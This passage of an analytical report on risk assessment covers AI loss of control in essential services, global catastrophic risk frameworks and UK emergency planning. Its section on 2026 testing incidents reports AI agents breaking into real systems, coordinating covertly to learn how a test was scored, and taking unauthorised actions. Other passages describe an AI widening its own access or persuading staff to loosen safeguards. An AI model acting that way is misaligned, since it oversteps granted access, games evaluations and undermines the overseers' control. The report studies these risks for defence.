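Stix and colleagues expect people to loosen such limits over time. They warn of a *state of vulnerability*, in which a capable AI system has, or could get without further human help, enough access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. This trigger, which they call a *catalyst*, may be *misalignment*, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a *pure malfunction*, in which the system breaks. In one such malfunction, some of OpenAI's early models responded to a question about one very rare string of characters by explaining the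 word "distribute".

Society could lose control of an AI in an essential service through a series of human decisions. For example, a grid operator might limit its AI to controlling 100 megawatts. The limit costs the operator money on days when the wind changes quickly, so managers raise it to 400. After a storm, they connect the AI to the district switches because it can respond faster than their staff. Each change may be reasonable, but together they could give the AI control of the grid without anyone having decided to hand it over.

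An AI system could also create the conditions for losing control of it. It might exploit a software flaw to reach resources nobody meant it to have, or persuade a poorly informed employee to grant it more permissions.

According to Stix and colleagues, a society in a state of vulnerability will very probably face a loss of control eventually. Avoiding this would require every AI system in essential services to work without misalignment or serious malfunction for its entire service life. Because nobody could prove in advance that a system would do this, they conclude that every deployment would be a gamble.

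This argument is weaker than it looks. It includes no probabilities, and disaster is not likely just because most branches of a diagram lead to it. Similarly, the share of simulated futures in which the Colorado plan fails is not its probability of failing. "Eventually" could also be a very long time. If the chance of a disastrous catalyst is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%, but at 0.01% a year it is 1%. If engineers start at 1% and halve the risk every year, the total chance over all future years stays below 2%.

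Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth, so it makes sense to prepare for the bad ones. Stix and colleagues recommend avoiding the state of vulnerability if possible. If society enters it anyway, they recommend acting as though a loss of control is coming and continuing to hold it off.

### The testing incidents of 2026

The playbook treats the danger of AI systems getting around their limits as fairly speculative. Within a year there were real cases, all in cybersecurity tests.

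In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. There were roughly 700 agents, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but together they could pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

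Anthropic's models entered real systems because the company had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

In another test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions while it had internet access, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this test with the misconfigured ones.

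The British case fits the playbook's category of access that people grant, and the OpenAI case fits its category of access that AI systems obtain for themselves. A misconfiguration fits neither category very well, because nobody chose to give the models a connection and the models did nothing to create it. An assessor would have to test whether the connection works, because a list of permissions shows only what people intended.

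The incidents were hard to find even after they happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

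Access is only part of the explanation. Anthropic blamed its operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. When AISI later replayed its own scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person. Operators should therefore limit access where possible rather than rely on instructions.

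These incidents are only indirect evidence about essential services. Anthropic and AISI ran the models without the usual cyber safeguards and on tasks that involved attacking computers, neither of which would apply to a grid scheduler. Judged by their cost, the incidents would probably count as deviations. The playbook suggests that some deviations may be early warnings, but does not settle how to recognise them.

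### Services that need AI, and AI that needs services

Pendleton and colleagues compare the spread of AI to the way utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The stakes are higher with AI, because a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

AI is becoming essential to running energy grids, transport and communications. It runs in data centres, which themselves need electricity, water for cooling and telecommunications. A failure in AI or in the services it relies on can therefore disrupt the other, which can make the original failure worse.

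Suppose a storm causes a wide blackout, and the grid's control room relies on an AI in a distant data centre to plan the restart. The control room has backup power for 72 hours and the data centre for 48, but the telephone company's equipment that connects them has batteries for only eight. After eight hours, the control room and the AI still have power but can't communicate. If the controllers can't restart the grid by hand, the telephone company doesn't get its power back either. Each of the three organisations could have assessed its own backup and found it adequate.

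In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, calls for mapping, strengthening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on, so that the failure of one component doesn't spread. A joint exercise would quickly expose the eight-hour battery. Another proposal is to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, like power and water. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises the case made by the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants the US cybersecurity agency CISA to take the lead. The designation would bring federal help, but other departments already have roles in AI policy and might resist.

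Pendleton and colleagues want operators to apply established resilience standards to AI now, while companies are still building. They argue that current investment in AI can cover the extra cost, whereas later changes could be prohibitively expensive. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and acting early seems right here because a manual control or a longer-lasting battery is useful whatever AI turns out to do.

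### Keeping people who can do the work

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) gives an example from before the AI boom. Many US government systems run on COBOL, an old programming language that few people still learn. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits going.

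Price argues that a mistaken forecast can cause a shortage of workers. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Ten years later, his advice still looks premature. If students avoid a profession because they expect it to disappear, or employers stop training people for it, the profession may run short of workers before AI can do their work.

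The decline can be hard to notice. Suppose 40 people at a grid company can run the system by hand, and an emergency would require 20 of them. The company stops training new operators, and 5% of those remaining leave each year. After ten years 24 are left, and in the fourteenth year the number falls below 20. Nothing breaks that year, and the company's emergency plan probably still lists manual operation.

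Losing staff who can take over from the AI also makes it harder to control. A company can safely switch off a misbehaving system if its staff can take over within the hour. If they can't, switching it off causes a blackout, and managers will be tempted to leave it running. A deviation could then become a bounded loss of control even though the AI itself hasn't changed. In the scenario where the AI locks out administrators, recovery is slow partly because there are too few staff.

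People may also be needed most when AI is least reliable. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI can handle uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggles with cascading failures and crises unlike anything in its training. They propose limiting its autonomy through four modes of human oversight, matched to the task and the severity of a potential failure.

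Price proposes something like a military reserve, in which public programmes train essential workers, preserve their knowledge and maintain their skills. The idea is sensible, but reservists who never do the job may not be much use in a crisis. A utility could instead run part of its system by hand for a day every few months, which would keep staff in practice and show whether manual operation still works. This would also cost money and cause some mistakes, so managers will want to stop after a few years without a crisis.

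### Living with AI accidents

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, 2026) applies Perrow's theory of accidents to AI. Companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that were already complex and tightly coupled, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents". Most would be far smaller than a catastrophe, but together they would be costly. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, almost a quarter of companies already using AI said they used agents at least moderately. Only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

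Jackson compares these accidents to fires and looks for firebreaks. Many of the proposals, such as narrow permissions and limits on how fast an agent can act, resemble the playbook's. Jackson would apply them to other companies' agents too. For example, a supplier could cap the number of orders it accepts per hour from a customer's agent, in case the agent orders a part thousands of times instead of once.

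Jackson argues that infrastructure operators should be able to distinguish AI agents' traffic from other traffic and block it if necessary. They should also be able to rebuild a service without AI, even if the older methods are less efficient. Data centres need a way to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without shutting off everyone else's. Such a system is currently hard to identify, so the operator might have to choose between tolerating the harm and cutting off a hospital that uses the same data centre.

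All this requires governments to know where AI is in use, which they often don't. *Navigating the uncharted* sets out the plans of AISI's Societal Resilience Team, which advises the British government. One of the team's four priorities is overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as those involved in running energy grids or telephone networks. The others are emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets.

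The team plans to map which sectors and groups use advanced AI and for what, including uses that employers haven't approved. It would then study who is most vulnerable and how individual harms could cascade, develop indicators to track the risks over time, and test possible remedies. These steps resemble those of an ordinary vulnerability assessment. Mapping the unapproved uses may be the most valuable part, because a utility can't plan for a tool's failure if it doesn't know its engineers rely on it.

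### Will the limits last?

The main objection to limiting an AI's access is that the limits won't last. Companies and countries that give their AI more freedom may gain an advantage over those that don't, and a capable system may find ways to widen its own access. Stix and colleagues accept both points, so they expect their framework to work now and in the near future, but perhaps not beyond.

Jackson replies that caution can be a competitive advantage, because long-run success depends on the benefit from AI minus the cost of its accidents. In Jackson's illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI after the leader but has 5% lower accident costs can eventually overtake the leader.

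How soon depends greatly on how large those costs are. Suppose AI benefits each country by 100 a year, and the more careful country starts five years late.

| Leader's accident costs per year | Leader's net gain per year | Careful country's net gain per year | Years until the careful country catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | About 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 105 |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 405 |

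A 5% saving decides the race only if accidents cancel out nearly all the benefits. Better risk management might save much more than 5%, but a company that expects few accidents will still see little reason to slow down. It also doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. Jackson acknowledges that companies may hesitate to protect themselves if a careless neighbour's accident can spread to them anyway, and suggests collaboration or government leadership.

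Competition is weaker in some essential services than in others. Many water companies and electricity networks are local monopolies whose prices are approved by a regulator. The regulator could require them to limit their AI's access and keep manual controls, and let them recover the cost through bills. Nobody has that kind of authority over rival armies. AI companies racing each other to automate their own research also face much more competitive pressure than a water company does.

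Stix and colleagues propose several layers of defence against AI systems that widen their own access, including testing before deployment, technical controls, monitoring by both people and AI, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They would also rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

Layers of protection help only if they don't fail together, and two monitors that run on the same AI model may miss the same problems. At least one layer should also be out of the AI's reach. Power grids already have protective relays, devices that disconnect equipment when the current or frequency leaves a safe range. An AI can't change the settings of a relay that has no network connection, although it might persuade an engineer to change them.

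## Global catastrophe: starting from the systems that could fail

After a national blackout, other countries can send engineers and fuel, but a *global catastrophe* leaves nobody outside to help. Researchers often reserve the term for events that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Such events are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency from experience, and several of the possible causes are new.

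Most studies start from a list of hazards and assess how likely and how deadly each one is. Some researchers start instead from what people need to survive and ask how they could lose it.

### Six hazards for the US government

In 2022, the US Congress ordered an assessment of the worst risks facing humanity over the next 30 years. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the law defines *existential risk* as the potential for human extinction, and *global catastrophic risk* as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. RAND's assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), examined six hazards.

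| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | About 300 metres wide: every 100,000 years; about 3 km wide: every 10 million years | Craters and telescope observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to more than 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
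| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of over 4°C | Good for the next few decades, weaker after that |
| Pandemics | Natural ones will become more common | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered diseases |
| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen; weak on when, where and with what global effects |

They concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The danger from asteroids and volcanoes is steady or falling, so the increase comes from human activity.

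The evidence is uneven across the hazards. For nuclear war, estimates range from negligible to more than 80%, which is close to having no estimate.

Willis and colleagues did consider vulnerability. For each hazard, they looked for ways to make it less likely, interrupt it, soften its effects and recover from it. But sorting remedies by hazard affects which ones people find. Under AI, they list nothing for reducing the severity of a catastrophe, and they call response and recovery "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. Someone assessing vulnerability would conclude nearly the opposite, because a measure such as keeping staff who can restart the power grid by hand would help in many of the possible disasters.

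### Systems, spread and failed prevention

In 2018, Avin, Wintle and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed another way to sort global catastrophes. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* divides each one into three parts: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit that harm.

| Part | Main groups | Examples |
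|---|---|---|
| Critical systems | Physical and chemical cycles of the Earth; cells and bodies; ecosystems; society and technology | The water and carbon cycles; human organs; food chains; food supply, health care, electricity |
| Global spread | Events with direct global effect; air and water; things that copy themselves; human networks | A very large asteroid; dust; viruses, computer worms and ideologies; airports and the internet |
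| Failed prevention | Individuals; institutions; relations above the level of institutions | Short-term thinking; bad incentives or too few staff; weak international monitoring and enforcement |

The critical systems form a hierarchy in which the higher ones depend on the lower ones. People need working bodies, bodies need working cells, and cells need the right physical conditions. Food supply and health care are near the top. They keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks, so losing them could do more harm than the event that disrupted them.

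Spread has its own category because most breakdowns stay local. When one region's harvest fails, for example, others can send food. Mechanisms of spread can combine, as when a virus copies itself and aircraft carry it between continents.

The main example groups three hazards with different causes. A large asteroid impact throws up dust, a super-eruption fills the upper atmosphere with haze, and a nuclear war could fill it with soot from burning cities. In each case, winds spread the particles around the world, less sunlight reaches the ground, and harvests fail, perhaps for years.

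Food production that can continue through years of reduced sunlight could therefore help against all three, whereas deflecting asteroids helps only against asteroids. The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, whom Avin and colleagues cite, have proposed food sources such as mushrooms grown on dead wood and bacteria fed on natural gas.

RAND's figures show how much this grouping can matter. An asteroid 3 km wide has about a 0.001% chance of striking in a given century, which would hardly justify a large emergency food programme. A super-eruption has about a 0.67% chance. With an invented 5% chance of a nuclear war large enough to dim the sun, the chance of at least one of the three would be about 5.6%. Most of that total comes from the invented figure, and if it were 0.1% instead, the total would be about 0.8%.

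The shared remedy may also work better for some of these hazards than for others. A food plan that relies on factories, ports and fuel supplies could succeed after an eruption, when these would still work in most countries, but fail after a nuclear war, when many might not. Avin and colleagues caution that a remedy doesn't become a priority just because it addresses several risks, since probability, effectiveness and cost matter too.

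They filled in the first two parts for eight scenarios, from asteroid impact to weaponised AI, but left the third for later work because it splits each scenario into many. A pandemic that starts because nobody was monitoring sick animals needs different remedies from one that escapes from a laboratory. The escape could result from a careless worker, a shortage of staff or weak international inspection. Their example of an institutional failure is the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, before which the authorities supervising Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Governments can change an arrangement like that more easily than they can stop a volcano, so the unfinished part may be the most useful for policy.

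Researchers can also use the classification to look for unfamiliar dangers by combining a system and a mechanism that nobody has studied together. With 20 systems, 10 mechanisms and 30 kinds of failure, there would be 6,000 combinations, most of them harmless or impossible. Even checking every one wouldn't rule out a surprise, because a danger might involve a system missing from the list.

### Boring apocalypses

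In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) objected that research on extinction concentrates on spectacular hazards, when civilisation might instead decline through a series of ordinary failures. Like disaster researchers, they divided risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure, describing the hazard as what kills us and the vulnerability as how we die.

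They sorted vulnerabilities by how people come to have them, borrowing some distinctions from law.

| Kind | Origin | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Simply existing | Needing air, water and food |
| Passive | Omission: nobody has built a defence | No asteroid defence; little investment in food for a volcanic winter |
| Active | Negligence: what people have built or do makes them weaker | Security flaws in widely used computer chips; worldwide reliance on a few crops |
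| Intentional | Someone keeps the weakness on purpose | Intelligence agencies that keep software flaws secret; nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning |

Passive and active vulnerabilities can be built, institutional or cultural. The flawed chips are a built vulnerability, a lack of international crisis management is an institutional one, and a public that laughs off disaster warnings is a cultural one.

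Liu and colleagues divide exposure in the same four ways. People sometimes knowingly choose to be exposed. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although it knew the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. Residents had reasons to return that were unrelated to survival.

The categories suggest different remedies. No law can remove the need for air, but a government can pay for a missing defence or regulate careless design. Intentional vulnerabilities are also hard to remove, because somebody values them. Keeping missiles ready to launch on a warning makes accidental war more likely, but governments accept that risk because they think the policy deters attack.

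In practice, the categories overlap. Misaligned AI appears among the intentional vulnerabilities, although most people would call it a hazard and few developers would want it. AI also appears among the exposures.

The paper's boldest claim is that a minor event could bring down a sufficiently fragile civilisation. Liu and colleagues support it with historical collapses and a comparison to a sandcastle that falls when someone adds one more grain. But past collapses were regional, and other societies survived them. The paper points out that formerly separate civilisations have now merged, so a collapse might no longer stay regional. That makes the scenario more plausible, but it doesn't show how fragile the merged civilisation is.

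### Risks that the global system creates

More recent research treats the world's economies, technologies and politics as one connected system that produces many of its own hazards, including nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI. UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) makes a similar point in the title of its first chapter, "Human choices drive risk". The people and companies involved in creating these hazards often have good reasons of their own to continue, even if the combined result is dangerous.

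The system can also amplify a small event. In March 2021, one container ship got stuck in the Suez Canal and held up billions of dollars' worth of trade. Such amplification is probably becoming more likely as countries become more closely connected, crops and suppliers become less varied, and people depend more on technology that no single person fully understands.

Closer connections do have benefits. Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam compare them to tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder becomes much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade in food is similar. A country with a bad harvest can import grain, but if several major exporters fail to supply it in the same year, many importers run short at the same time.

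A *latent risk* lies dormant until something else changes. If governments were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and a war stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly when people were least able to cope. Assessors who examined the war and the spraying separately would miss this. Another latent risk is that survivors of a collapse would have to rebuild industry without most of the easily reached coal and oil, which earlier generations had already burned.

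This research explains how disasters grow, but nobody can map the whole global system or measure how much each trend adds to the danger. Its advice, such as keeping backups and using a variety of suppliers, is sensible but rather general.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how vulnerable civilisation is to technologies that nobody has invented yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck.

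His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In his version, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments couldn't keep this secret for long, because other scientists would work it out, just as several teams independently found the PHP flaws in 2026. Governments also couldn't confiscate all the glass and metal. Sooner or later, a few angry or deluded people would begin destroying cities.

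The hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

The *semi-anarchic default condition* is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way of making states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

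A new technology could devastate such a world in four ways.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful states gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times as strong as in reality |
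| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it without knowing | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The physics experiment is far-fetched, but scientists have made mistakes of this kind. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fortunately, scientists were right when they calculated during the Second World War that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

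### Four remedies and their dangers

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. The first is to restrict technology. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective research, a policy known as *differential technological development*. For example, governments could discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers and fund better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

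The second remedy is to change people's motives. This would help if only a few states had the dangerous technology, but much less if everybody had it. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%.

Halving the number of willing attackers can reduce the risk by much less than half when we don't know how many attackers a catastrophe would take. Suppose the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. If 1,000 people are willing, they cover three of the six factors of ten, so there is a 50% chance that they are enough. If 500 are willing, the chance is log₁₀(500) ÷ 6 = 2.7 ÷ 6, or 45%, which is only a tenth lower.

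The third remedy is preventive policing good enough to stop practically every attempt. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

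Policing doesn't help if states are the danger. The fourth remedy is therefore global governance strong enough to ban a weapon and inspect every country for it, or to make every country cut its pollution.

The last two remedies are dangerous, as Bostrom acknowledges. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and people who knew that someone was always listening might stop saying anything unconventional. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took it over, no independent country would remain to show a better way.

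Timing makes the choice harder, because a surveillance system would take years to build, but instructions for a new weapon could spread online within days. States could build the system beforehand and leave it mostly switched off, but its existence would still make oppression more likely, and the weapon it was meant to guard against might never be invented.

He also mentions milder measures against the misuse of biology, which seem more useful in the near term. These include background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that individuals don't need their own machines to make it.

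Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Objections to the hypothesis

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that mass surveillance, proposed as a way to prevent catastrophe, could itself cause one. They see little evidence that it has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also point out that the organisations most likely to create dangerous technologies, such as powerful states and large technology companies, are often the ones that would run the surveillance.

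Governments have a record of using emergencies to gain power. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack and to keep far more of its military activity secret. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate policies for preventing extinction before governments adopt them.

Some of Bostrom's defenders say critics misread him. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on an online forum, treats him as arguing for more surveillance. Replying to the essay, a reader objected that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in a narrow case, where a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions.

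The reader is partly right. Bostrom makes his claims conditional, and he says the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. But he also makes a broader claim than the one the reader defends, which is that civilisation would need real-time worldwide surveillance to have a general ability to deal with inventions that make mass destruction easy.

The objection about surveillance shows that the remedy might be worse than the risk, but the hypothesis could still be true. The American record against terrorism is also not a very good test of the panopticon, which would be far more intrusive than anything the United States has tried.

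Cremer and Kemp also say Bostrom dismisses the obvious alternative of not developing certain technologies. They cite weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned its hostile use and seems to have curtailed further research. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Bostrom supports giving up particularly dangerous lines of research. But the treaty is good evidence that states can sometimes agree to stop. It is weaker evidence that a ban would work on a weapon a student could build at home, because modifying the weather takes aircraft and a large organisation.

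Disaster isn't inevitable, though the image of the urn can make it seem so. Anyone who keeps drawing will eventually find the black ball if there is one, but the urn might not contain one, and new inventions can protect people from earlier ones. The hypothesis also sets no date, so a government can't use it to decide whether to act this decade or next century. No run of harmless inventions, however long, could disprove it. Still, the gaps it describes in policing and international cooperation are real, and some possible inventions would turn them into disasters.

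### Hazards or vulnerabilities first?

Cremer and Kemp complain more broadly that the most influential researchers on extinction take hazards one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone. This favours hazards with a dramatic story, such as rogue AI, over those that wear societies down, such as climate change. It can also be misleading about individual hazards. A moderate volcanic eruption near vital infrastructure could do enormous damage through its knock-on effects, but it would be too small for a list of supervolcanoes.

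They would rather ask how much an event or process increases the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable the world is and how people would respond. Their framework includes *response risk*, the danger that comes from the response itself, as with Bostrom's panopticon.

Cremer and Kemp's argument shows that a list of hazards can't measure risk on its own, but not that researchers should pay less attention to AI. When they wrote in 2021, the case for extinction by AI was largely speculative. Since then, AI agents have broken into real systems during tests, which makes at least the first steps of such scenarios easier to believe. Accounts of how climate change might lead to the collapse of civilisation also involve a good deal of speculation. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to continue studying hazards.

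The opposing argument is that prevention must come first because some hazards would kill everyone, however well prepared people were. Liu and colleagues accept this for a few extreme cases. Food stores and good government would not help if a physics experiment destroyed the Earth. An AI that was hostile to people and much more capable than them might be another such case, because it could look for whatever weaknesses remained.

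This argument is sound for unsurvivable hazards, but few hazards are clearly unsurvivable. Physicists consider the chance of a planet-destroying experiment negligible. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics could kill billions, but the death toll would depend partly on food and medicine, and on whether some communities could isolate themselves. For such hazards, halving the chance of the event reduces the risk of catastrophe as much as halving the chance that the event becomes a catastrophe.

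The best approach can also depend on whether the priority is to avoid global catastrophe or extinction. Suppose there is a 2% chance per century of an event that blocks sunlight for years. Such an event would lead to a global catastrophe half the time and to extinction 1% of the time, and emergency food would cut both figures by four fifths. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance per century of an unsurvivable hazard, which a prevention programme would halve. Emergency food would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the prevention programme. But it would lower the risk of extinction by only 0.016 points, so the prevention programme, at 0.05, would be the better way to avoid extinction.

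| | Chance of global catastrophe, including extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Emergency food | 0.3% | 0.104% |
| Prevention programme | 1.05% | 0.07% |

Emergency food does far more to prevent a catastrophe, but the prevention programme does more to prevent extinction. Two people could agree on all the numbers and still disagree about which to choose. Some philosophers give extinction overwhelming priority because it would also rule out all future lives. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people share this view, and they want researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from estimates of its likelihood.

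But people would dispute the numbers too, especially the 0.1%, which nobody knows how to measure. If it were 0.01%, emergency food would be the better protection against extinction as well.

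## The United Kingdom: combining assessment with horizon scanning, scenarios and exercises

The British government starts its emergency planning from a list of hazards. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, it has added other tools to catch what such a list misses, including a study of slow-moving risks, larger national exercises, and *red teams*, groups asked to attack or challenge a plan. A public inquiry and two parliamentary committees have examined the system closely, so outsiders can see fairly well where it failed and what ministers did about it.

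### How officials score a risk

The list, called the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. Since 2008 the government has published a version for the public, the National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office (2023), the 2023 edition was the first to follow the structure and method of the classified assessment, and it left out only a small number of highly sensitive details.

Each risk belongs to a *lead government department*. For a national power cut, this is the energy department. Its officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version of the event that they consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score its likelihood and impact on these scales from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

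| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Expert panels, each with an independent chair, then challenge the department's work.

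Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters over five years, but that of deliberate attacks over two, because those threats change faster. A 10% chance scores 4 over either period, although it equals about 5.1% a year over two years and about 2.1% a year over five. A reader who compares two such risks on the chart will therefore underrate the attack.

The words used for the numbers can mislead too. The government labels a likelihood of 5–25% "High" in its guide, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the same range as "highly unlikely". Both make some sense, since a 10% chance is high for a national disaster, but the disaster still probably won't happen.

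### The wrong pandemic

A peer recalled in a House of Lords (2023) debate that, before 2020, British officials believed other governments regarded their risk assessment as a "gold standard". For years, officials had ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks. Britain also ranked second in the world on the Global Health Security Index.

The 2017 register's entry for pandemic flu described a scenario in which up to half the population fell ill and as many as 750,000 people died. A separate entry for new infectious diseases, which covered coronaviruses, projected up to 100 deaths. By January 2023, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people in Britain.

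Officials had imagined a disaster even larger than COVID-19, but they had planned for a flu pandemic. They assumed nobody could stop the disease from spreading, and concentrated on coping with large numbers of sick and dead people. When the coronavirus arrived, the country had no system that it could expand quickly to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them, and its stockpile of flu drugs was useless against it.

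Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She found "fatal strategic flaws" in how the government assessed risks and planned to manage them. The bodies responsible for emergency planning were "labyrinthine", and health and social care had been running close to or beyond capacity even in normal times.

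An error in the scenario tends to spread to everything based on it, because officials derive planning assumptions from the scenario, use them to size stockpiles, and then check readiness against the same assumptions. Someone who had asked what Britain would lack in a fast-spreading epidemic of any disease might well have noticed the shortage of testing, although this is easier to say in hindsight.

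Exercises did produce some of the right warnings, but they are of little use if nobody has to fix the problems they reveal. In Exercise Alice in 2016, officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. A much larger flu exercise that year, Cygnus, showed that the country couldn't cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only 8 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

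### The Lords committee of 2021

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, had already criticised the whole system. The committee questioned 85 witnesses and saw a restricted version of the classified assessment. It found that too much secrecy kept local planners and businesses from getting information they needed, and that the system was biased against risks that were unlikely but very harmful.

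They also objected that the assessment didn't account for long-term risks. At the time, officials looked only two years ahead. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 2% chance of happening in two years but an 18% chance in twenty. A growing danger is even easier to miss. If a technology is almost harmless now but will be very dangerous in ten years, officials looking two years ahead will give it a low score until there is little time left to prepare.

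The committee also complained that officials prepared for each risk in isolation. A chart that lists a national power cut and a water supply failure separately doesn't show that water pumps need electricity. Like the town's services that shared one supplier, power and water are much more likely to fail together than if they were independent.

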